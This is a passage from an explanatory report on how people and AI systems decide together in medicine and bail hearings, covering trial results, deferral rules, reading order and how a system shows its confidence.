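Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians, working from summaries that did not reveal the officer's group, then judged whether treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the assistant,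 but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The decrease appeared only after adjustment, and the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant. Adjusting makes sense because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the assistant saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401, while at the Pipeline clinic they saw 90 and 585, respectively. Still, the result is weak evidence of a benefit because its direction depends on the adjustment.

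The documented quality of care did improve. The physicians graded the records of 2,000 visits, and with the assistant the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74 percent higher and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71 percent higher. Some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into the records being graded. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the model cost to run, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

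The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the assistant's advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians judged the officer's response to the advice clinically unjustified in 716 cases. Since officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, at least 521 of the unjustified responses came from officers who followed only part of it or none. Underreliance may therefore have reduced the trial's effect.

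An earlier study at the same clinics suggests that encouraging clinicians to use the assistant matters. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reported 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with a nearly identical assistant. The paper credited active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool, whereas the trial added no incentives. It counted errors, however, so it does not show that patients recovered more often.

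### Risk scores at the bail hearing

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the arrested person must deposit cash bail or may sign a promise to return, called a signature bond. The judge may see the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal record to score, from 1 to 6, the risks of missing court and committing a new crime. It also flags a risk of violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

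*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which clerks gave the judge an algorithmic assessment only when the case number ended in an even digit. In early data from 1,891 cases, the judge gave a signature bond to 705 of 943 people without the assessment and to 705 of 948 with it.

The assessment did change some decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and 25 percent when the judge had. The totals barely changed because some decisions shifted towards bail and others away from it.

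It is hard to measure whether those changes were improvements. A missed court date shows that a judge was wrong to trust someone with a signature bond, but nobody can directly count the unnecessary cash bails, because nobody can see what the people given cash bail would have done without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Ben-Michael and colleagues get around it by using the random assignment. Let *a* be the share of arrested people who would return to court if they received a signature bond. Apart from chance, *a* is the same in both groups. Some of these people do receive a signature bond, and the rest receive bail they did not need, so

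unnecessary bail = *a* − share who received a signature bond and returned.

In Imai and colleagues' counts, 51.64 percent of the group without the assessment received a signature bond and returned, compared with 51.05 percent of the group with it. Unnecessary bail was therefore 0.59 percentage points more common with the assessment, whatever the value of *a*. The opposite mistake, a signature bond for someone who then missed court, was also more common with the assessment, by 0.19 points (23.31 percent compared with 23.12). Mistakes rose by 0.78 points in total, a difference that chance could easily produce in a trial of this size. With slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

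No court let the formula decide alone, but the researchers could calculate limits on how well it would have done. It would have imposed more unnecessary bail, since it recommended cash bail for 36 percent of people and the judge imposed it on 25 percent. Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad unnecessary bail is considered to be. If the only concern is missed court dates, the data support the judge's decisions over the formula's when an unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. If the only concern is violent crime, the threshold is 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime.

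The judge therefore did better than the system, at least if unnecessary bail counts as a harm, but combining the two brought no gain, contrary to the 2024 average. One likely reason is that the assessment gave the judge little new and useful information. The judge already had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes described the defendant's record, job and family. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that even the best simple rule for when to show the assessment, mostly in cases with many risk factors, would reduce mistakes about new crimes by only one percentage point.

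Decisions can also change for particular groups even when the average effect is zero. Imai and colleagues found signs that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, while racial differences stayed about the same. All these results are interim and cover about 40 percent of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final report to the county.

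The selective labels problem also arises in child welfare, where hotline workers decide which reports of abuse to investigate and may never learn what happened in a family they screened out. Ben-Michael and colleagues cite Cheng and Chouldechova's 2022 case study of such a hotline among work on why recommendations may fail to improve decisions. One reason is that people follow some recommendations and ignore others.

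### Why a better answer may change nothing

A corrected diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to a different treatment and that treatment works better. In an invented example, an assistant corrects 60 diagnoses among 1,000 clinic patients, 20 of whom would have had a treatment failure without it. Of the 60 patients, 30 would have received the same drug anyway, and another 25 would have recovered on either drug, so five are better off. The Kenyan trial's central estimate was also five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

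A trial needs many patients to detect a difference that small. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent. Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works for the trial's sponsor, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The result in Kenya therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

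The clinics also had less room for improvement than many others, because Penda Health already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback. The assistant did not change how often officers prescribed antibiotics for fever, and Agweyu and colleagues think this may be because the practice is so ingrained.

In court, decision support may change a decision without changing what happens to the defendant. Some defendants pay cash bail and go home, just as they would have if they had signed a bond. Others sign a bond but stay in jail because immigration officials or another authority has asked the jail to hold them.

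A trial can also miss benefits that appear only after its follow-up ends. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect that may need surgery. Without the alert, she said, he would have gone home. His cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days, and under the trial's method his visit would then have counted as a success unless someone had found the defect in that time.

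## How does the person's role change the team's results?

The knee radiologists had to record a diagnosis before they saw any advice, while the judge in Dane County received the risk scores before deciding. A hospital or court can use the same software either way, or let it handle some cases alone. Each arrangement gives the person a different role, and the table describes five common roles.

| The person's role | What the person sees, and when | Who can overrule whom |
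|---|---|---|
| Judge of a recommendation | The case and the system's answer together | The person can accept, change or reject the answer |
| First reader, with the system second | The case alone, then the system's answer after recording their own | The person can keep or revise their own answer |
| Second reader, after the system | The system's full analysis, before writing their own | The person can depart from the analysis |
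| Reader of the cases passed on | Only the cases that the system does not decide | The person decides those cases, and nobody overrules the system on the rest |
| Partner with a separate sub-task | The material for their own part, and often the system's finished part | Each controls one part, though the person usually approves the whole |

A person who approves each action of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, is also judging recommendations.

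In most of these roles the person makes the final decision, but what she can base it on differs. Someone who reads the case before seeing the system's answer has her own opinion to compare with it. Someone who sees the answer along with the case may never form her own opinion, and someone who reads only the cases passed on to her cannot correct a mistake in the others.

### The role that researchers have studied most

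In experiments, the person usually judges the AI's recommendation. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorts 54 experiments by how the team members depend on one another, who leads and how they communicate. The largest group, "AI Assistant", has 18 experiments, in which one AI recommends and one person decides. Across all 54 experiments, the AI advised its teammates in 32 and managed them in two, whereas people managed in 20 and advised in four.

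The AI Assistant group includes experiments in which people saw the AI's answer before giving their own and others in which they saw it afterwards. In one experiment, the AI labelled a picture, for example with a dog's breed, and the person then chose the final label. In another, the person estimated the price of a house, then saw the AI's estimate and adjusted their own. Results for "AI assistants" therefore cover two different roles.

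The next two groups of experiments are less like ordinary decision support. Eleven had teams of at least three, such as a simulated reconnaissance flight with an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer. Another six paired one person with one AI in tasks that neither could finish alone, such as a cooking game in which each player could do only some of the steps.

These counts come from a narrow literature. Hughes and Habli searched for the phrase "human-AI team" and left out papers about "human-AI collaboration", so they missed much of the medical research. Only one of them sorted the papers. In health care, Strong and colleagues found that most studies were about interpreting diagnostic tests. Fewer looked at screening and triage, where a system is more likely to decide which cases a person reads.

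### Does it matter who goes first?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customized version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and point out where the two differed.

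In the AI-first group, 27 doctors saw the diagnoses and next steps the system suggested before giving their own. In the human-first group, 43 doctors answered using ordinary references, then gave the system the case and their answers, read its response and decided whether to revise. Graders scored each response on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
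| Human-first doctors, before seeing the system's answer | 75% |
| Human-first doctors, final answer | 82% |
| AI-first doctors, final answer | 85% |
| System alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favour of human-first to 8 in favour of AI-first, and the researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The trial therefore does not establish whether the order has a small effect.

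The AI-first doctors scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, with an interval from 1 to 16. That interval is probably too narrow, because the test described in the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), compared individual cases even though each doctor had answered several. The human-first procedure also went wrong more often. Six doctors did not follow it in every case, and the system failed to show its comparison of the two analyses in about 10 percent of cases.

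The trial had no separate group working without AI. The 75 percent is the average of the human-first doctors' own first answers, so their rise to 82 percent includes any gain from looking at the case again. After they saw the system's answer, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps went up in 52 cases and down in 12.

The system alone had the highest average score, so neither group showed synergy. But that average is based on only 30 responses, and it did not differ significantly from the doctors' scores with the system. The 90 percent reported for the system in the paper's abstract appears to be a rounded median.

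Giving doctors a defined role may have mattered more than the order. An earlier trial used the same cases and scoring but gave doctors ordinary access to GPT-4. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that these doctors scored 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. Everett and colleagues credit the better result in their trial to the collaborative design, because the model alone had not improved. But fewer of their doctors were new to generative AI (8 percent, compared with 32 percent in the earlier trial), and a facilitator showed them how to paste the whole case into the system.

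### Who influences whom

An answer that comes first can pull later judgements towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Everett and colleagues suspect that anchoring made the system's answers more persuasive to the AI-first doctors. They say *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), an imaging study with veterinary radiologists, found such an effect.

In the human-first group, the doctors' answers influenced the model. The researchers had told the model to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers, but it received the case and the answers at the same time. In 48 percent of a sample of 29 cases, the model's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's. In 29 matching cases from the AI-first group, where the model had not seen a doctor's answers, its list included all three of a human-first doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3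 percent of the time.

If the model receives a doctor's wrong diagnosis before analysing the case, it may include that diagnosis in its list, and the doctor may take this as confirmation. The doctor and the model then share more mistakes, which lowers the best accuracy they could reach together. Designers can prevent this by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer. It is harder to stop the model's answer from influencing a doctor who has already seen it.

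In a pooled analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues, clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made an initial judgement first. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. The analysis's abstract is in Fitton (2025), *Nature: Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a post on a health forum.

This fits the four failures in Campagner and colleagues' datasets, where doctors who had committed to a wrong answer often kept it despite correct advice. But Liu and colleagues compared results across studies, and those that showed both together may also have used easier cases or better systems.

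Another reason for caution is that a team's results can improve when the person accepts more of the system's advice, even if she is no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a doctor and a system disagree in 100 cases, and the system is right in 60 of them and the doctor is right in the other 40. If the doctor accepts the advice in 30 percent of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, she gains 18 correct answers and loses 12, for a net gain of six. If she accepts it in 70 percent, she gains 42 and loses 28, for a net gain of 14. If the system were right in only 40 of the 100 cases, the same change would increase the net loss from six to 14.

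An order of work that makes people more open to advice will therefore do well in studies where the system is stronger than the person. It could do harm where the system is weaker, for instance on a group of patients that was rare in its training data. Having the doctor judge each case before seeing the system's advice also has a practical advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. It leaves a record of the doctor's unaided judgment, which a hospital needs to work out which cases the doctor should read at all.

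### When should the system pass a case on?

Under deferral, the system decides some cases and passes the others to a person. Let *m* be the chance that the system is right about a particular case, and *h* the chance that the person is. Both depend on features of the case, such as the quality of the scan. Let *d* be 1 if the system passes the case on and 0 if it keeps it. The chance of a correct decision is then

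*d* × *h* + (1 − *d*) × *m* = *m* + *d* × (*h* − *m*).

Passing the case to the person changes the chance of a correct decision by *h* − *m*, which is positive only when the person is more likely than the system to be right. To get the most correct decisions, the system should pass on exactly those cases. If the person's time is scarce, it should start with the cases where *h* − *m* is largest. If some mistakes do more harm than others, the rule should compare the expected harm from the person's decision and the system's, instead of their chances of being right.

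With correct values of *h* and *m*, the team cannot do worse than its better member, because the rule could keep every case or pass every case on. The team achieves synergy whenever each member is better on some cases. In an invented example, the doctor gets 80 of 100 diagnoses right and the system gets 85.

| Scans | System right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|
| 60 routine scans | 57 | 51 |
| 20 blurred scans | 12 | 10 |
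| 20 scans of patients who have had surgery | 16 | 19 |
| All 100 scans | 85 | 80 |

The doctor does better than the system only on patients who have had surgery, so the system should pass those 20 scans to the doctor. The team then gets 57 + 12 + 19 = 88 right, and the doctor reads only a fifth of the scans.

A simpler rule would be to pass the doctor the cases that the system is least sure about. In this example those are the blurred scans, and passing them on gives 57 + 10 + 16 = 83. That is lower than the system's score alone, because the doctor is even worse than the system at reading blurred scans.

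The doctor could in principle beat deferral's 88 by judging all 100 scans with the system's advice, because deferral uses only one answer per scan. Suppose the answer to each scan is yes or no, the doctor and the system make independent mistakes within the yes scans and within the no scans, and the doctor keeps every answer they agree on. Both would be right on roughly 70 scans, and they would disagree on about 26. To match deferral, the doctor would have to settle about 71 percent of the disagreements correctly. The knee radiologists settled 49 percent of theirs correctly, and the endoscopists 69 percent.

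The 227 radiologists in Pranav Rajpurkar's study gained nothing, on average, from the AI system's advice. With people like them, a team may get more out of the system by dividing the cases between person and system, provided that each is better on some identifiable kind of case.

### Learning the rule from past cases

A hospital has to estimate *h* and *m* from past cases for which it has the system's answer, the doctor's answer without the system, and the correct answer. It can use these cases to train one statistical model to predict from the features of a new case whether the doctor would be right, and a second to predict whether the system would be right. The deferral rule compares the two predictions.

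Designers can also train the system itself to complement the person. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Wilder and colleagues on detecting breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The training procedure used information about pathologists' strengths and weaknesses to make the model more accurate where they were weakest and to teach it when to defer to them. The scan example shows why this can help. If the system got 18 right instead of 16 on patients who have had surgery, the team would gain nothing, because the doctor would still read those scans and get 19 right, but two more correct answers on the blurred scans would raise the team's total to 90.

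The system's confidence, even if perfectly calibrated, estimates only *m*. Estimating *h* takes data about the person, ideally the one who will read the cases. Suppose a colleague gets only 15 of the 20 post-surgery scans right. Passing them to her gives 84 correct answers, one fewer than the system would get by itself.

Axis Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently* reports on a study from Rajpurkar's laboratory in which AI tools helped some radiologists more than others. The study considered specialty, years of practice and earlier use of AI. It measured the effect of assistance rather than unaided accuracy, but its results suggest that a single rule fitted to the average radiologist may not suit others.

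Data on the person's performance also become harder to collect once deferral begins. The doctor no longer reads the cases the system keeps, so the hospital cannot tell from new records whether she would have done better on them. If her skill or the patients change, earlier estimates of her performance may be wrong without anyone noticing. The hospital can guard against this by sending her a small random sample of the cases the system would normally keep.

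### Fewer readers in Swedish breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software helped decide how many radiologists would read each one. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this AI-supported screening or to standard double reading in 2021 and 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

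The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The radiologists therefore still judged the software's advice, but its score determined how much human attention each woman's images received. A score below 10 removed the second reader, though the software could not clear a woman by itself.

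| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of the cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The image-reading workload fell by 44 percent. If workload means the number of readings, only about one mammogram in ten still had a second reader.

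The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without. The trial's aim was to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20 percent. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its aim because the upper limit was just below 1.20. Lund University describes the result as 12 percent fewer interval cancers, which is correct as a count, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

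Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may still have helped, because some would have been larger by then. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis.

Sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones, so the higher sensitivity does not settle this. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78 percent. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

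The trial changed the number of readers and added the scores and marks at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. The single readings account for the saved work. Radiologists may have detected the additional cancers because of the marks, or because they examined images with a score of 10 more carefully. The trial also did not test the software alone, so it does not show whether the radiologists and the software achieved synergy.

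### Could the software clear women by itself?

The next step towards full deferral would be to have nobody read low-scoring mammograms. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version that MASAI used gave a score of 10 to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found. If nobody had read the mammograms with lower scores, about one in eight of those cancers would have gone undetected. A newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5 percent of the same cancers.

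Both versions gave a score of 10 to only about 45 percent of the interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. Nearly all of the newer version's improvement was on cancers that radiologists were already finding. Updating the software also changes which women get a second reader, so a hospital should recheck its rule for assigning second readers after each update.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, added software as a third reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score exceeded a set threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this did better than conventional reading. The software could prompt a discussion, but it could not anchor the radiologists' first judgements or overrule them. Unlike MASAI's arrangement,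 this one does not reduce the number of first readings.

Some systems already diagnose patients without a specialist reading the image. Sánchez describes a trial of one for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in 900 people with diabetes. The system detected 87.2 percent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it. This may be acceptable where specialists are scarce and many people would otherwise not be examined. But about one in eight people with the disease would be wrongly cleared, and no specialist would check their images and notice the mistake.

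### Giving each a separate part of the work

A person and a system can each do a different part of every case instead of dividing up the cases. In an invented example, checking a new patient's medicines has two steps, compiling the list and deciding what to prescribe. The system compiles a correct list for 95 percent of patients and the doctor for 80 percent. Given a correct list, the doctor decides correctly 95 percent of the time and the system 80 percent. If both steps have to be right and mistakes are independent, either one working alone succeeds for 76 percent of patients. If the system compiles the lists and the doctor decides, the team succeeds for about 90 percent.

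Dividing the work this way achieves synergy without anyone having to choose between two answers, which the knee radiologists did badly. But neither the doctor nor the system repeats the other's work, so if the system leaves a drug off the list, the doctor may make a sensible decision based on an incomplete list. A doctor who checks every list for missing drugs can catch such mistakes, but loses some of the time saved by dividing the work.

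Computer-aided colonoscopy partly divides the work between software and doctor. The software marks possible growths on the video. The endoscopist also looks for growths, moves the instrument, decides what each marked spot is and removes it if necessary. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients with the software and 40.4 percent without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1 and 20.3 percent. Most of the gain in the first trial came from adenomas smaller than a centimetre, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

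There is some reason to expect the same from other kinds of teams. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that when groups of people outperform their individual members, the improvement in many cases comes from members taking on complementary parts of the work.

A 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in pooled experiments with generative AI. On average, teams did worse than the better of their two members, the person or the AI, working alone. Experiments in which people and AI handled different sub-tasks showed larger gains over the person alone (p = 0.005) and better results relative to the better member (p = 0.031) than experiments in which they did not. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one.

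These results do not show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The researchers who ran each experiment chose the arrangement to suit their task, and tasks that divide easily differ from those that do not. A report is easy to split into research, drafting and checking, but a yes-or-no reading of an X-ray is harder to divide. Experiments with divided work may also have used better models or more skilled participants. Vaccaro and colleagues tested one feature at a time, so their analysis, which they call exploratory, cannot separate these explanations.

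The result for synergy is the weaker of the two. It draws on the 171 results that included the AI working alone, and it is one of many comparisons. If six features were tested against two outcomes and none had a real effect, twelve independent tests would have about a 31 percent chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.031 or lower. Synergy may also be easier to show on a divided task, because the person and the AI each have to do the whole task when working alone, including the part that suits them least.

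A fixed division of work may not be best, either. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 experiments on human-AI teams and concluded that people should be able to change what they delegate as a task moves from one phase to the next. They did not formally assess the quality of the experiments, so their conclusion is more a reasonable design idea than an established result.

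To test whether dividing the work helps, researchers would have to give similar people the same task and system, then randomly assign some to judge complete recommendations and others to do a separate part of the work. Everett and colleagues' trial used this design to compare reading orders, but even 70 doctors were too few to detect a difference of three points.

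## How should a system show how confident it is?

The endoscopists had to judge their AI device's confidence from how steady its label was. Many systems show their confidence directly, usually as a number such as 80 percent, which is useful only if it is accurate.

### What calibration measures

If a calibrated system gives 80 percent confidence to each of ten diagnoses, about eight should be right. Ten cases are too few to check whether a system is calibrated, because even a calibrated one would get exactly eight right only about 30 percent of the time.

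Most systems give different levels of confidence to different cases, and an overall average can hide large errors. Suppose a system gives 90 percent confidence to five diagnoses and gets three right, and gives 50 percent to another five and gets four right. Its average confidence and its overall accuracy are both 70 percent, but it was less accurate on the diagnoses to which it gave higher confidence.

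The expected calibration error (ECE) picks this up. It sorts the cases into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

In the example, accuracy is 60 percent in the 90 percent bin and 80 percent in the 50 percent bin. Both gaps are 30 points, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.30. A perfectly calibrated system would have an ECE of zero, given enough cases.

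### Why a calibrated system can still mislead

In the invented example of 100 scans, the system was right on 85, but on only 12 of the 20 blurred ones. If it reported 85 percent confidence for every scan, it would be perfectly calibrated over all 100. But a doctor looking at a blurred scan would see 85 percent confidence when the system is right on only 60 percent of blurred scans.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which concerns the average error rate, from discrimination, which concerns telling right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for none. A system that reports 85 percent confidence on every scan and is right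 on 85 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

Calibration can also fail when the cases change. Another hospital might have 60 blurred scans, 20 routine ones and 20 from patients who have had surgery in every 100. If the system's accuracy on each kind stayed the same, it would be right about 71 of the 100 scans while still showing 85 percent. The hospital would need to check the figure against its own cases before relying on it.

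Even a confidence figure that is correct for blurred scans is an average over many patients. The doctor may know a fact about a particular patient that the system didn't take into account and that makes the figure wrong for that patient.

### What risk is high enough to act on?

A probability does not tell anyone what to do until they compare it with a threshold. Let *p* be the chance that a patient has a disease, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Treating the patient has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not treating has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Treating is therefore better when

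*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is a risk of 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent. For 100 patients who each have a 15 percent risk, treating everyone produces 85 false alarms, for a total harm of 85. Treating no one misses 15 cases, for a total harm of 15 × 9 = 135.

A 15 percent risk may well be low compared with other patients' risks, but it is high enough to justify treatment. A screen that labels it "low" would therefore point the doctor towards the worse choice. The message "no disease, 85 percent confidence" has the same problem because it presents the same estimate in a way that sounds reassuring.

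The threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be for this patient. A designer who decides where "low" ends makes that judgement for every patient. It would be better to show the number next to a threshold that the clinic chooses and the doctor can change.

Calibration also matters more near the decision threshold. Showing 60 percent when the true risk is 80 percent leaves the decision the same, but showing 8 percent when the true risk is 12 percent changes it. The ECE still counts the first error as five times as large as the second.

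### Six ways to show one estimate

Designers can present the same 15 percent risk of a blood clot in the lung in several ways.

| Form | What the doctor might see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "15% risk of a clot" | The risk at which to act |
| Frequency | "15 of 100 similar patients have a clot" | The risk at which to act, and what counts as similar |
| Verbal label | "Low risk" | The number and the cutoff for "low" |
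| Colour band | A green or yellow mark | The number and how close it is to the next colour |
| Prediction set | "Pneumonia or clot" | Which is more likely, and by how much |
| Silence below a threshold | Nothing | Whether the risk is near zero or just under the threshold |

Colours are also ambiguous, because they can stand for how likely a condition is or how serious it would be. The assistant in the Kenyan clinics used red for a critical concern. If a system used green to mean "unlikely", a doctor used to red meaning "critical" could assume that a deadly condition marked green was not serious.

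A percentage and a frequency contain the same information. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) chose frequencies because earlier research had found that people understand them better.

### Confidence changed reliance more than accuracy

Zhang and colleagues paid 72 online workers to predict whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases, each participant made 40 predictions. They recorded their own prediction first and then chose between it and the model's. Half the participants also saw how often the model was right about similar people, for example 8 times out of 10.

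In a study by Zhang and colleagues, participants who did not see the model's confidence chose its prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the confidence chose the model's prediction more often when it was above 80 percent, and apparently less often when it was below 60. This also happened when participants had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction. Zhang and colleagues call this better-calibrated trust, but they measured behaviour, which is reliance, not trust.

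Showing the confidence figures did not make the final decisions more accurate. Participants were right 65 percent of the time on their own, and the model was right 75 percent of the time. As with deferral, a low confidence figure helps only where the person is more likely to be right than the model, and participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. When the model's confidence was high, participants usually agreed with it already, so there were few disagreements to correct.

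Some participants knew that their version of the model did not use marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. They relied on it about as much as others relied on the full model. This was reasonable, since leaving out marital status only lowered the model's accuracy on test data from 84 to 83 percent. A doctor who knows about a patient's nosebleeds may have a much larger advantage over the system, and a low confidence figure could help more then. The experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight conditions, so it could have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

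Telling people only a system's overall accuracy gives them even less information. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76 percent of the time, but their accuracy rose to only 49.8 percent after they saw its answers. They would have scored far higher by copying the AI if it was as accurate on these questions as it had been before. Each additional point on the scale of confidence in their first answer cut the odds that they would adopt conflicting advice by 42 percent, which would lower a 50 percent chance of switching to about 37 percent.

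### People's own confidence drifts towards the system's

To choose well between her own answer and the system's, a person has to compare the system's confidence with her own. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that the system's confidence can change the person's. They gave 270 online participants in the United States the same kind of income task. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and then another 40 alone. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 questions, and its average confidence was 80.4 percent. Participants were right about 64 percent of the time without its help.

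When participants worked with the AI, their confidence in their own answers moved about 0.4 standard deviations towards the AI's average confidence. Most of this shift remained when they worked alone again. The shift was similar whether the AI advised them, worked as an equal partner or made the decision while they watched.

Participants' confidence moved closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence level made them more overconfident. At the start, more confident participants were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but this link had almost disappeared by the end (0.03).

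Among participants who received advice, those with a higher ECE rejected correct advice more often and made less accurate final decisions. The correlation with accuracy was weak (−0.22), perhaps partly because each person's ECE was calculated from only 40 answers in four bins. If a perfectly calibrated person gives ten answers at 80 percent confidence, the share they get right will differ from 80 percent by about ten percentage points on average, just by chance.

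Li and colleagues did not include a group that answered all 120 questions without AI, so some of the rise in confidence could come from growing familiarity with the task. But familiarity does not easily explain why participants who started out more confident than the AI tended to become less confident.

Asking people to record their own confidence first does not stop it from drifting toward the AI's. Participants recorded theirs on every question before they saw the AI's answer, but they had already seen its confidence on earlier questions. Immediate feedback on whether their answers were right weakened the effect, and their confidence in the last stage was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. In many clinics and courts, feedback comes months later or not at all, so a hospital would have to collect it deliberately and show doctors how often they were right.

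### A short list instead of a number

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposes a system that does not ask people to judge when to trust it. The system gives them a short list of possible answers, called a prediction set, and they must choose from the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with pictures in 16 categories. They built the sets as follows:

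1. Take some pictures with known answers that the classifier did not learn from. They used 120.
2. For each picture, record 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
3. Choose how often the set may miss the right answer, say 10 percent of the time. Sort the 120 scores from lowest to highest and take number 109, which is 121 × 0.9 rounded up, as the cutoff.
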